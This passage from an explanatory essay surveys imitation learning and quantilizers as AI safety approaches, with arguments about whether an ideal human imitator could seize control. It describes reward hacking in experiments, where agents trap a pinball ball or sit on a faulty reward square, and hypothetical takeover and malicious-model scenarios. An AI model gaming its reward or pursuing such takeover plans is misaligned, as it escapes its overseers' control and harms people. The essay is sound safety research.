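The bound grows with the square of the horizon, H. With an error rate of 0.1%, it allows about 5 wrong steps in a task of 100 steps and about 500 in a task of 1,000. An imitator that recovered immediately from every error would average 0.1 wrong steps in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one.

Newer results are more encouraging if some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the human distribution exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 proof by Foster and colleagues about training with the usual cross-entropy loss. Under that condition, the Hellinger distance D between whole sequences from the network and from people shrinks as the training data grows, and doesn't depend on their length. D limits how much more often the network can do anything,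 including something extreme, than people do. If people take an extreme action in 1% of sequences and D is 0.01, the network does so in at most 2%.

If no setting reproduces the human distribution, the guarantee fails. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the squared distance can then grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, even when a much better setting exists. Ignoring constants, a best possible D of 0.01 could become about 0.3 over 1,000 tokens, which is too large to rule out much. Any objective that adds up separate losses for each token has this weakness in the worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that a network of limited size may be unable to represent the distribution of all text on the internet, so the guarantee probably doesn't hold for language models. How close they come to the worst case is an empirical question.

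In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe a failure that starts in training, unlike errors that build up while a model runs. They gave networks a map of several paths leading out from one starting point, named a goal at the end of one path, and asked for the route. During training, the network is given the correct earlier steps when it predicts each new one, so it can get almost every step right by following the only available connection. Only the first step requires knowing which path leads to the goal, and the networks failed to learn it. The average loss can therefore be low even when a network fails at the one step that requires planning. Training networks to predict several tokens at once solved the problem in some settings.

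Neither kind of error necessarily makes behavior extreme. An imitator in situations unlike its training data may just become incompetent or repetitive. But imitation no longer provides assurance that its actions there are as moderate as a person's, and that assurance would be most useful when autonomous agents carry out long tasks.

### Language models as predictors of human choices

Centaur is the largest attempt so far to make a language model match human decisions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, a base model, on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They used the ordinary cross-entropy loss, applied only to the participants' responses, so this was imitation learning with no reward.

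On people who were not in the training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per response, compared with 0.58 for Llama without fine-tuning and 0.56 for specialized psychological models. Centaur typically gave a person's actual response a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for plain Llama. It also outperformed plain Llama on experiments with new cover stories, an extra option or an unfamiliar subject. Plain Llama's higher loss suggests that next-token prediction on general text leaves much of human decision-making unlearned, even in simple laboratory tasks.

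These scores measure how well a model predicts a person's next choice from that person's real earlier choices. An agent has to continue from its own choices, and the evidence on how well Centaur does this conflicts. Binz and colleagues had it do so on three tasks and found human-like results, including in the spread between individuals. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. In one of their tests, two options gave a reward 80% and 20% of the time, and the odds switched after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner well, but when it played by itself it adapted only weakly to the switch, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that was now rewarded less often. The post-trained version of Llama predicted less accurately but adapted better.

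The learner in that test was a computer model, so the result provides little direct evidence about people. Namazova and colleagues also used human data from a task in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur did not show this pattern when it ran on its own, although Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration on the same kind of task. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such models in general, which is that Centaur predicts how a story about a participant continues rather than taking part in an experiment. Predicting the next line accurately does not guarantee that a model will behave believably as a participant.

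Post-training also changes how closely a model matches human behavior. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compares 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version. The researchers described a game up to the point where a person had to decide, then measured how well the probabilities the model gave to each option correlated with 10,050 real decisions. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining and repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the base model did better in 213 comparisons and the post-trained model in 22. The prompt format did not cause the gap, and asking the models to predict what a human would do did not close it.

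The result reversed in simpler settings. Post-trained models won 57 to 14 on games played only once and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of bargaining, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts models from how people behave toward how people think one should behave. Post-trained models therefore predict well when the two are similar, but miss the retaliation and bluffing that develop as people react to each other.

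Their paper also cites a 2025 finding by Liu and colleagues that language models predict more rational behavior than people show. The new results only partly support this. In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, than base models' predictions were (average correlations of 0.41 and 0.28). But people's actual choices were closer still, at 0.62, so neither kind of model predicted more rational behavior than people showed in these games.

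Predicting other people's choices is also different from choosing. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, from October 2026, reports how often recent post-trained models accepted gambles instead of a sure amount. GPT-5.2 gambled in 99.2% of trials where the gamble had the higher expected value and in 2.6% of those where it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, at 83.5% and 10.8%, and the older GPT-4o mini took more than half of the unfavorable gambles. People often turn down favorable bets because they dislike losses, so GPT-5.2's pattern looks more like maximizing expected value than copying human choices. The comparison included no base models, so it cannot separate the effect of post-training from that of greater ability. Picking the better of two small gambles is also very different from pursuing a goal by extreme means.

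## Quantilizers and sampling from human-like actions

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a compromise between imitating people and maximizing reward. It picks at random among the better things a person might do. Its main attraction is a proven limit on how much harm this selection can add, even if nobody knows what the harm would be.

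### How a quantilizer chooses

MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, gives the example of a program whose task is to win money on the stock market. A maximizer would not care if it accidentally caused a crash, because its utility function, the score it gives to outcomes, covers only the money. A quantilizer with the same utility function works as follows:

1. Start with a trusted distribution p, which gives each action a probability. This could be how often people would take each action in the same situation.
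2. Rank the actions by expected utility, from best to worst.
3. Go down the ranking, adding up the actions' probabilities under p, and stop when the total reaches a chosen fraction q.
4. Draw one action at random from this top part, in proportion to p.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 samples from the highest-scoring actions that together make up 1% of what people do, however many different actions that is. It chooses each action above the cutoff with probability p(a)/q, where p(a) is the probability that a person would take that action, and never chooses actions below the cutoff. If an action straddles the cutoff, only the part of its probability needed to reach 1% counts.

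In Gans's example, the flawed training reward ranks output C first, A second and B third, although people choose C only 2% of the time. A quantilizer that uses this reward as its utility function would behave like this:

| q | A | B | C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.743 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
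| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

Some selection helps here because it removes the mediocre output B. But C makes up a larger share of the top q fraction as q falls, and at q = 0.05 the results are already worse than plain imitation.

At q = 1, the quantilizer samples from the whole distribution, so it is a pure imitator. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer that considers only actions people might take. With a language model, this restriction excludes very little, because the model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

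MIRI describes quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. However, a satisficer in Simon's sense might build a maximizer, because that can be a very effective way to meet a threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people rarely would. For the same reason, a quantilizer trying to reduce cancer deaths would be less likely to give people some other fatal disease, even if that plan scored highly on its utility function.

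### What the theorem guarantees

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under p. Actions above the cutoff become 1/q times as likely, and actions below it are never chosen. An action at the cutoff becomes at most 1/q times as likely, because some of its probability may fall outside the top q fraction.

The limit on harm follows from this. Let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability for action a, and let c(a) be the harm from a that the utility function leaves out. If c is never negative, then:

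Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of sampling directly from p. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore causes at most 10 times that harm on average, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times, even if the designers don't know what c is.

Taylor also showed that no agent can get more expected utility than a quantilizer while meeting the same guarantee about harm. If an agent took some action more than 1/q times as often as p does, and all the harm came from that action, the agent would violate the guarantee. To meet it for every possible kind of harm, an agent must therefore keep each action's probability at or below p(a)/q. The agent gets the most expected utility within these limits by giving the highest-ranked actions their maximum probability and working down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1, which makes it a quantilizer.

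This makes the quantilizer the best choice for someone who knows nothing about the hidden harm except its average under p. Someone who knew which actions were harmful could do better by ruling them out. The KL penalty that many developers use in reinforcement learning is a related limit, but it restricts an average over actions instead of capping each one.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee in terms of what the designers really want. True performance is the explicit reward U plus a hidden part I, which the designers did not write down. Suppose that I is never positive and that its average in human demonstrations is no lower than −k. The quantilizer's average true performance is then at least:

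E_Q[U] − k/q

Lowering q raises the explicit reward but increases the possible hidden loss. In *When to use quantilization*, a forum post from the same year, Carey explains that selection is worthwhile if some fairly common actions score much better than average. If all common actions score about the same, pure imitation has the better guarantee.

Carey also shows that an agent that maximizes the sum of the reward and a bonus for imitation can lack this protection. Such an agent tends to settle on one fixed action. When the range of actions is continuous, any single action has probability zero under p, so the limit on average harm does not restrict how harmful that action could be.

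If hidden effects can be good as well as bad, a quantilizer's guarantee still holds in a weaker form as long as the hidden benefits have an upper limit. If the benefits have no limit but the harms do, either imitation or maximization has a better guarantee than anything in between. If neither has a limit, only exact imitation has any guarantee, because a quantilizer might stop taking a common action whose hidden benefits had made up for harm done elsewhere.

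Suppose, for example, that half of ordinary actions cause 1,000 units of hidden harm and the other half bring 1,000 units of hidden good. People do no harm on balance, but their expected harm, counted without the good, is 500. The limit on expected harm for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is therefore 5,000, which is more than even the worst action can cause. The quantilizer could choose only harmful actions and still satisfy the theorem. Carey thinks it is fair to assume unlimited effects in both directions for general-purpose autonomous agents, since ordinary acts can have large and complicated consequences later. Quantilization is more promising for limited tasks where doing slightly better than a person is enough, and where either the reward or the demonstrations reflect everything that matters.

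### Rare disasters over many decisions

Suppose that people take a disastrous action once in a million decisions. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in ten thousand. The quantilizer reaches this limit if the action scores in the top 1%, and never takes the action if it scores below that cutoff. A disaster caused by exploiting a flaw in the utility function will probably score well, so the quantilizer will probably reach the limit for the failures that Taylor wanted to prevent.

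Small risks add up over time. If each decision carries an independent risk r, the chance of at least one disaster in n decisions is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Over 10,000 decisions, this is about 1% for pure imitation but can reach about 63% for the quantilizer. Pure imitation also reaches 63% after a million decisions.

Scale therefore matters even for people who want no selection at all. *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI* (Biddulph, 2026) proposes systems that imitate particular people as closely as possible. Biddulph expects enormous benefits from running many copies faster and more cheaply than humans can work. Those copies could also make a million decisions very quickly, and Biddulph grants that powerful simulators could still be very harmful.

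Actions that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. An agent that quantilizes two decisions separately, with q = 0.1 each time, can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely. Over ten decisions, a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly.

Ranking complete plans and drawing once from the top fraction q brings the limit back to 1/q, but the limit then applies to the risk of the whole plan. If 1% of human plans covering 10,000 decisions contain a disaster, the top 1% of plans might all contain one. So for long tasks, the guarantee is useful only if q is much larger than the chance that a person would cause a disaster at some point during the task.

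### Experiments with human players

The theorem also assumes that the agent has the trusted distribution itself. Carey tested quantilizers that had only a sample of human play, on three simulated tasks where the explicit reward was a poor proxy for the real objective.

| Task | Real objective | Proxy reward | Human games | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Reach the finish quickly | Position to the right at each step | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
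| Hopper | Keep hopping and move forward | Average forward lean | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Score highly without trapping the ball | Game score | 380 | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept bouncing |

Carey played the Mountain Car games alone and shared the Hopper games with a student volunteer. The pinball games came from an existing collection. For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the human games by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a network to imitate the players' moves in those games. Carey then compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the games and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy reward.

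In all three tasks, the maximizer earned a high proxy reward but did badly on the real objective, and the quantilizers did better. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation, while those with a larger q hardly improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks, but the maximizers are the only baseline it outperformed on all three.

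The quantilizer succeeded in Hopper because human players who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so selecting for lean selected better games. In theory, success was more likely in Video Pinball, the only task in which the hidden part of the objective could never be positive. Carey suggests that errors may have arisen because the agents had only a sample of the human distribution and because the trained networks only approximated a true quantilizer. Sample size may explain part of the difference, since the top 1% is about 38 games in Hopper but only about 4 in Video Pinball.

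An earlier experiment used no human data. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) placed agents in a small grid with one, two or four goal squares worth 0.9 each. Another square displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. An agent using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the faulty square. A quantilizing agent observed similar rewards but earned far more true reward, though its results varied much more.

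These experiments support quantilization as a defense against a bad proxy, but pure imitation also protects against one. The case for quantilizing instead of imitating depends on improving on human performance without losing much safety, and the improvement was clear only in Hopper.

### A language model as the trusted distribution

Taylor suggested weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them, but nobody can write those weights down for a complicated task. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) considers getting them from a language model trained on human text. The prompt would say that a good person wants to accomplish the task and is about to describe how. A program could then draw N answers and return the one that scores highest. This method, called best-of-N sampling, is a practical approximation to a quantilizer with q = 1/N, since *BOND* (2024) shows that it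 makes no output more than N times as likely as it was under the original model. *Whether or Where?* (2026) explains that true quality can still fall as N grows.

Jermyn doubts that this would add much to the language model itself. A single sample should be about as safe and as capable as a random good person's plan. Such a plan is very unlikely to lead to world takeover, but also very unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are rare in the distribution. Asking for an unusually capable person's plan improves the answers but also raises the risk. A brilliant biologist, for example, might invent something valuable that also makes engineered pandemics easier.

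Drawing more samples creates the same trade-off. With enough samples, the best answer may come from a simulated biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or from an ordinary one having the best insight of their life. It may also come from a simulated AI pretending to be a biologist. The prompt cannot exclude every bad character, since someone who mistakenly believes they are good also fits the description.

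Jermyn is also concerned about how much computing power selection takes. Each bit of selection halves the set of acceptable answers, so picking the best of about 1,000 samples provides about 10 bits. Getting 20 bits would take about a million samples. Jermyn suspects that developers would gain more by using the same computing power for a larger model.

One reply to the post objects that Jermyn makes the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than agents that don't start from human behavior, not to make language models safer. The same reply considers an unsafe training distribution a more serious problem than the trade-off between safety and selection, and suggests training a second model on the selected answers to avoid repeated sampling. Another reply suggests training a model on data that includes rewards, then asking it directly for behavior with a reward in the top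 5%. That would also avoid repeated sampling, but most web text doesn't come with rewards.

Nobody has settled how best to build a quantilizer. In a 2026 discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI said it was an open problem how to train one. *Quantilization*, an overview page on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, presents the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

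Better prediction could leave a quantilizer with little to choose from. A model that predicted one person extremely well might assign 99.9% probability to a single action. Even if every alternative scored better, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would still take that action 90% of the time. The useful variety in a trusted distribution comes either from differences between people or from things a person could easily have thought of but didn't.

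### An optimizer with a few bits of choice

A more basic objection, based on counting selection in bits, is that a quantilizer is an ordinary optimizer that can output only a short message. If so, it should be no safer than other systems with restricted output, which safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

An optimizer that can send n bits has 2ⁿ possible messages, so it can pick any of the first 2ⁿ entries in a numbered list of random draws from the trusted distribution. On average, one in every 1/q draws is in the top fraction q, so the optimizer needs only about log₂(1/q) bits to identify one, or about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. With slightly more bits than that, it can do at least as well as the quantilizer.

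In the opposite case, suppose that the trusted distribution consists of random bit strings that a computer runs as programs. Any strategy with an n-bit program then has a probability of about 2⁻ⁿ. If q is at or below that probability, the quantilizer must pick something at least as good as that strategy, because the strategy and anything better fill the whole top fraction. The quantilizer is then as powerful as the optimizer, apart from a fixed number of extra bits. A short program can do a lot of damage, for example by starting a much more capable maximizer.

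Pointing to an item on a list works with any trusted distribution, but a quantilizer can match any short strategy only if the distribution makes short programs likely. A distribution of human actions doesn't meet this condition, since people don't carry out a dangerous plan just because it has a short description. An action that people take once in a million decisions has a probability of about 2⁻²⁰, so making it certain would take about 20 bits of selection. With only 6.6 bits, its probability stays below about 2⁻¹³, or one in ten thousand.

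The objection therefore doesn't defeat quantilizers that start from human actions and select only lightly. It is stronger when q is tiny, because the agent can then pick plans that people would almost never make. It is also stronger if the model is much more likely than people to produce dangerous plans.

### What sampling from a base model has in common with this

A base model sampled at temperature 1 is a quantilizer with q = 1 over its own learned distribution. It therefore doesn't favor the outputs that score best on some goal, and it takes extreme actions only as often as they occur in that distribution.

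A pure imitator has no utility ranking, so it cannot choose the better actions among those it has learned. It also has no assurance that the learned distribution can be trusted. With q = 1, Taylor's quantilizer theorem implies only that sampling from a distribution does as much harm on average as the distribution contains. The theorem limits how much harm selection can add, but it assumes that the starting distribution is safe.

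Reporting bias can make a base distribution learned from human text less safe than people are. If writers are 20 times as likely to record a disastrous act as an ordinary one, a disastrous act that people commit once in a million decisions makes up about one in 50,000 recorded acts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that learned from this text could commit it as often as once in 500 decisions.

The network's uncertainty can add to the problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that an imitator may have to give meaningful probability to an action the trusted person would never take, because it hasn't learned enough to rule the action out. Sampling at q = 1 leaves that probability unchanged, while a quantilizer with a smaller q can multiply it by up to 1/q.

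Common sampling settings are already mildly selective. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens that together make up, for instance, 95% of the probability. At each step this is a quantilizer with q = 0.95, except that it ranks tokens by how likely they are instead of how useful. This usually makes the text more ordinary. However, each token can become up to 1/0.95 times as likely, and over 500 tokens these increases could in principle compound to make a particular passage more than 100 billion times as likely.

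No choice of q limits the effect of a prompt, because the prompt changes the distribution before the quantilizer selects from it. A base model continuing a story about a ruthless trader may describe ruthless trades even at q = 1, where the quantilizer samples from the whole distribution.

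## Arguments that an ideal imitator of humans would be safe

A quantilizer is only as safe as the distribution it starts from. In a November 2025 paper in AI Magazine, Cohen and Hutter argue that a good enough imitator of people would at least not wipe out humanity. In earlier work with Neel Nanda on an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, they proved a limit on how often the imitator causes events that the person would rarely cause.

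### Why a takeover would be bad imitation

Cohen and Hutter consider an AI that gains enough control over humanity to leave everyone defenseless, then causes or allows human extinction. No human has ever had that much control, and very few who had it would accept extinction. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from any human. Since training pushes an imitator toward being indistinguishable from people, Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts a takeover should have to justify every step by which it would happen. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible.

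The claim that an ideal imitator would not cause human extinction is stronger than the claim that it would not seize control. Several rulers have tried to conquer much of the world and failed because others defeated them, so history provides little evidence of what people would do if they could succeed. An imitator with ordinary human abilities would presumably fail too, but one with much greater abilities might not. People have better reasons to reject extinction, since it would kill them, their families and their friends.

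Cohen and Hutter reject six objections. Three concern goal-directed subroutines inside the network, and one concerns a model that continues a story about a dangerous AI. The other two, from David Krueger and Paul Christiano, start from the principle that a learner should prefer simple explanations of its data.

### Whether optimal planning is simpler than human planning

Krueger's forum post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that a flexible model that learns to imitate human decisions should come to approximate the process behind them, including planning, but probably won't get that process exactly right. If people plan only a limited way ahead, or want only a limited amount, the model might learn to plan without those limits. It could then have the wrong goals and a reason to seek power.

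Cohen and Hutter restate this as an argument about simplicity. "Achieve X optimally" is often a shorter description than "achieve X as a human would". When a person's actions fit both descriptions, a learner that favors simple explanations will choose the first. In a similar situation later, it will pursue X optimally, which might involve taking control of humanity and devoting all available resources to X.

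They reply that an AI clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from optimal planning. This resembles a common objection to AI risk, that such a clever AI could work out what people want. That objection fails for reinforcement learners, which might understand what people want but still choose actions for the reward. It works better for imitators, because they are trained to get the human action right.

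A predictor also has to explain all of its data, and in most situations people plainly don't act optimally. The rival explanation would therefore have to assume optimal planning for particular goals in a few special situations and human planning everywhere else, which is more complicated than assuming human planning throughout. Developers couldn't collect data containing only optimal actions, because people can't reliably recognize them. Nobody has ever planned optimally in the sense the objection requires. Spending hours on the wording of a paper or making ever smaller computer chips is very thorough, but it is nothing like taking over the world to be sure of success.

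A rough calculation shows how quickly data can outweigh simplicity. Suppose that optimal planning takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than human planning, and that the learner halves an explanation's starting probability for each extra bit. Optimal planning then starts with an advantage of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1. But if optimal planning typically gives the observed action half the probability that human planning does, each observation removes one bit of that advantage, and none is left after 1,000 observations. A language model's training data contains far more observations than that.

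However, data can separate two explanations only where they predict different actions. The reply works well against an unlimited planner, which would have acted very differently from people all along. It is weaker against the smaller errors described in Krueger's original post. Someone who plans one year ahead and someone who plans ten years ahead will answer most emails the same way. Similarly, people may seek moderate wealth because that is all they want or because they can't get more. Both explanations fit most ordinary lives, but they predict very different behavior from a system that could easily get more. Records of people who became very rich or powerful provide some evidence, but none of those people had superhuman abilities.

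Cohen and Hutter also consider whether a messy learning process might settle on an explanation that is close to the right one. They expect an advanced learner to make the small correction, because training selects explanations by how well they fit the data. This again depends on whether the correction improves the fit. A neural network might also learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and it could be dangerous in between.

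Krueger was quite uncertain about how much the problem matters. Krueger noted that mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless, and that developers could restrict the model to forms that don't plan. But people may also base decisions on information the model doesn't have, Krueger added, in which case the model may learn a very different solution.

### Explanations that involve scheming intelligences

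Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a stranger possibility in 2016. According to Cohen and Hutter, he thinks the argument is possibly, but not likely, correct for the advanced systems that people will build.

The universal prior is an idealized basis for predicting any sequence of data. A predictor that uses it gives every computer program that could have produced the data a starting weight of about 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits. A program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The predictor discards programs that don't reproduce the data so far and averages the predictions of the rest by weight.

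Some short programs describe a universe with simple laws in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might realize that someone in another universe could be running their program to make predictions. They could then broadcast the kind of data that such a predictor is trying to explain. By luck, one broadcast might exactly match our records of human behavior, so the imitator would keep giving weight to the program that contains it. At a well-chosen moment, the inhabitants would broadcast an action that no human would take, and the imitator would copy it. They might choose an action that leads people to build an AI that serves the inhabitants' interests.

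Cohen and Hutter focus on the luck this requires. The inhabitants have to pick worlds that are important and open to manipulation, and one of their picks has to be ours. But a program could choose from the same set of worlds without any inhabitants. The two explanations have these parts:

| Direct explanation | Scheming explanation |
|---|---|
| Define important, exploitable worlds | Describe a universe whose inhabitants broadcast data from such worlds |
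| Specify which of these worlds is ours | Specify which of these worlds is ours |
| Specify where in our world the data come from | Specify where in our world the data come from |

The last two parts take the same number of bits in both cases. Cohen and Hutter claim that defining the worlds directly is much simpler than describing a universe whose inhabitants will do so, partly because intelligent beings need not behave this way. The scheme would take a lot of resources, its benefits are remote, and the inhabitants could never check whether it had worked. If the scheming explanation were still simpler, people should also believe that some such intelligence had produced everything they have experienced.

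Christiano's post suggests that schemers have an opportunity because an ordinary explanation must be long enough to describe both the laws of physics and the place where someone recorded the data. Cohen and Hutter answer that the schemers must identify the same place, so their explanation is no shorter.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former skeptic partly defends Christiano. The universal prior does not assume that data come from near a computer or a brain rather than from inside a star, so an ordinary explanation must use some of its bits to specify an inhabited planet. Schemers who only want to influence decision-makers would consider only such planets anyway, which saves those bits. But Cohen and Hutter's direct explanation has the same advantage, because it also starts from important worlds. The disagreement is therefore about whether a program needs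 more bits to define an important world or to create inhabitants who will look for one, and people can only guess at either number.

The former skeptic concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but assumes a lot about the other universe, which must have simple laws, intelligent life that appears fairly early, enormous computing power, and inhabitants who care about influencing universes they will never see. The former skeptic guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* also objects that the inhabitants of a universe that a computer can simulate could not work out what a predictor using the universal prior would do, because no computer can calculate that prior.

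Developers don't train language models by considering every possible program. A reader pointed out in a comment on the former skeptic's post that even a limit on running time would usually exclude programs that simulate a universe like ours. So although Cohen and Hutter's reply doesn't prove that scheming explanations have negligible weight in the universal prior, the objection gives little reason to expect trouble from a trained network. A network could still contain a predictor with its own goals, but that possibility doesn't depend on other universes.

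### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that can tolerate some bad explanations of its data. It learns from one person, the demonstrator, while it works. Before each action, it does the following:

1. It gives each model of the demonstrator a weight, based on a starting weight and on how well the model predicted the demonstrator's past actions.
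2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
4. It chooses an action with these probabilities. If the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and it uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

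Suppose that an imitator handles payments for a manager and has kept three models, one of them malicious:

| | Approve | Refuse | Empty the account | Ask the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | – |
| Model 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| Malicious model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | – |
| Imitator | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 |

The imitator cannot empty the account by itself, because two of the models assign that action zero probability. It will probably ask the manager instead. If the manager approves the payment, the malicious model loses six-sevenths of its weight relative to Model 1, which had assigned that choice seven times the probability. The imitator can reject the malicious action even if the malicious model has the largest weight, as long as it has also kept an accurate model.

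Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each choice consisted of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent and used an α of 10⁻¹⁴. A client would quit once the recommendations gave strong evidence that someone was not following the client's preferences.

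Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator averaged about 487 requests for help per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation on about three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help about 4% of the time when there was a choice to make. Its caution still affected its choices at step 1,000. For one combination of features, the models it kept gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator used 0.11, the lowest of these, although the agent's actual probability was 0.22.

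### What the theorem guarantees

Earlier formal work on imitation learning assumed that the learner could start again after a failure, like a driver who gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption and allow both the demonstrator and the environment to behave randomly and change over time. Their results depend on these conditions:

- One of the imitator's models must describe the demonstrator exactly.
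- The designers must set α below the starting weight w of this true model, preferably by a few orders of magnitude.
- For the guarantee about bad events, the world and the demonstrator must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This would fail if clients reacted differently to an email because they knew a machine had sent it.

The probability that the imitator always keeps the true model is at least 1 − α/w. If α is a thousandth of w, the probability is at least 99.9%.

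Let θ be the probability of asking for help at a given step, and let |A| be the number of possible actions. The expected total of θ³ over all future steps has a finite limit:

E[Σ θ³] ≤ s, where s = |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

The imitator therefore cannot keep asking at a constant rate forever, even a low one, because the sum of θ³ would grow without limit. But it may never stop asking. If θ fell as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps, the sum would be about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and continue to ask after that.

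The probability θ that the imitator asks the demonstrator to act limits how far it can depart from the demonstrator's behavior. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action itself. The demonstrator may also choose that action when asked, so the action's total probability is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if the demonstrator always acted. These factors multiply over time, so if the values of θ added up to 5, a sequence of events could become at most about 150 times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator always acting.

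The theorem limits only the sum of the cubes, though, and the plain sum over t steps could be as large as K = t^(2/3) s^(1/3). This makes the final guarantee much weaker. Suppose that a bad event would have probability p if the demonstrator acted throughout, and let y = K/(3p^(1/3)). The probability that the event happens while the imitator keeps the true model is then at most:

[K / (3 ln(y / ln(1 + y)))]³

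This approaches zero as p does, so events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. Cohen and colleagues value this because it assumes no limit on how bad an event can be. People may almost never take an action precisely because its consequences would be terrible.

But the bound falls extremely slowly. In an easy case with two possible actions, two equally likely models, an α of 0.1 and a million steps, K is about 493,000. The bound then falls below 100% only if p is less than about 10^(−214,000), which is smaller than any realistic risk. The total risk also includes the chance, up to α/w, that the imitator will discard the true model. The theorem shows that safe imitation is possible in principle without restarts, but it gives no useful estimate of the risk.

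The upper bound on how many times the imitator asks is just as loose. If all the models in the travel example had equal starting weights, the bound would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but each run has only 32,768 steps. The good results in that example come from the simulation rather than from the bound, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible.

They also prove an upper bound on KL(imitator ‖ demonstrator), whereas next-token prediction minimizes KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator). The bound grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average divergence per step approaches zero.

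### Why nobody can run the ideal version

If the imitator's models include every program, no computer can calculate their weights, since some programs never finish and there is no general way to identify them. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by considering only programs whose running time grows in proportion to the length of their input. The method is then computable in principle, but there are far too many programs to use it in practice. There are about 10³⁰⁰ programs 1,000 bits long, and a realistic description of a person would probably be much longer. The travel example was manageable because each model consisted of 12 simple, independent parts.

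A complex demonstrator also weakens the guarantee. A longer true model has a lower starting weight w, which requires designers to reduce α, so the upper limit on queries to the demonstrator grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/w. If the true model takes 100 bits, 1/w is about 10³⁰ and its fourth power is about 10¹²⁰. Watching the demonstrator before acting can help. When half of the models make a confident wrong prediction, the true model's weight nearly doubles in one step. But if the rival models almost always agree with the true one, its weight rises very slowly.

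Cohen and colleagues also offer no general way to estimate w, which designers need to do to choose α. They accept that a computational model will always differ somewhat from a real person, so the assumption that one model is exactly right will often be false. They suggest that the imitator may still be safe if the best available model rarely causes bad events, but they have not proved this.

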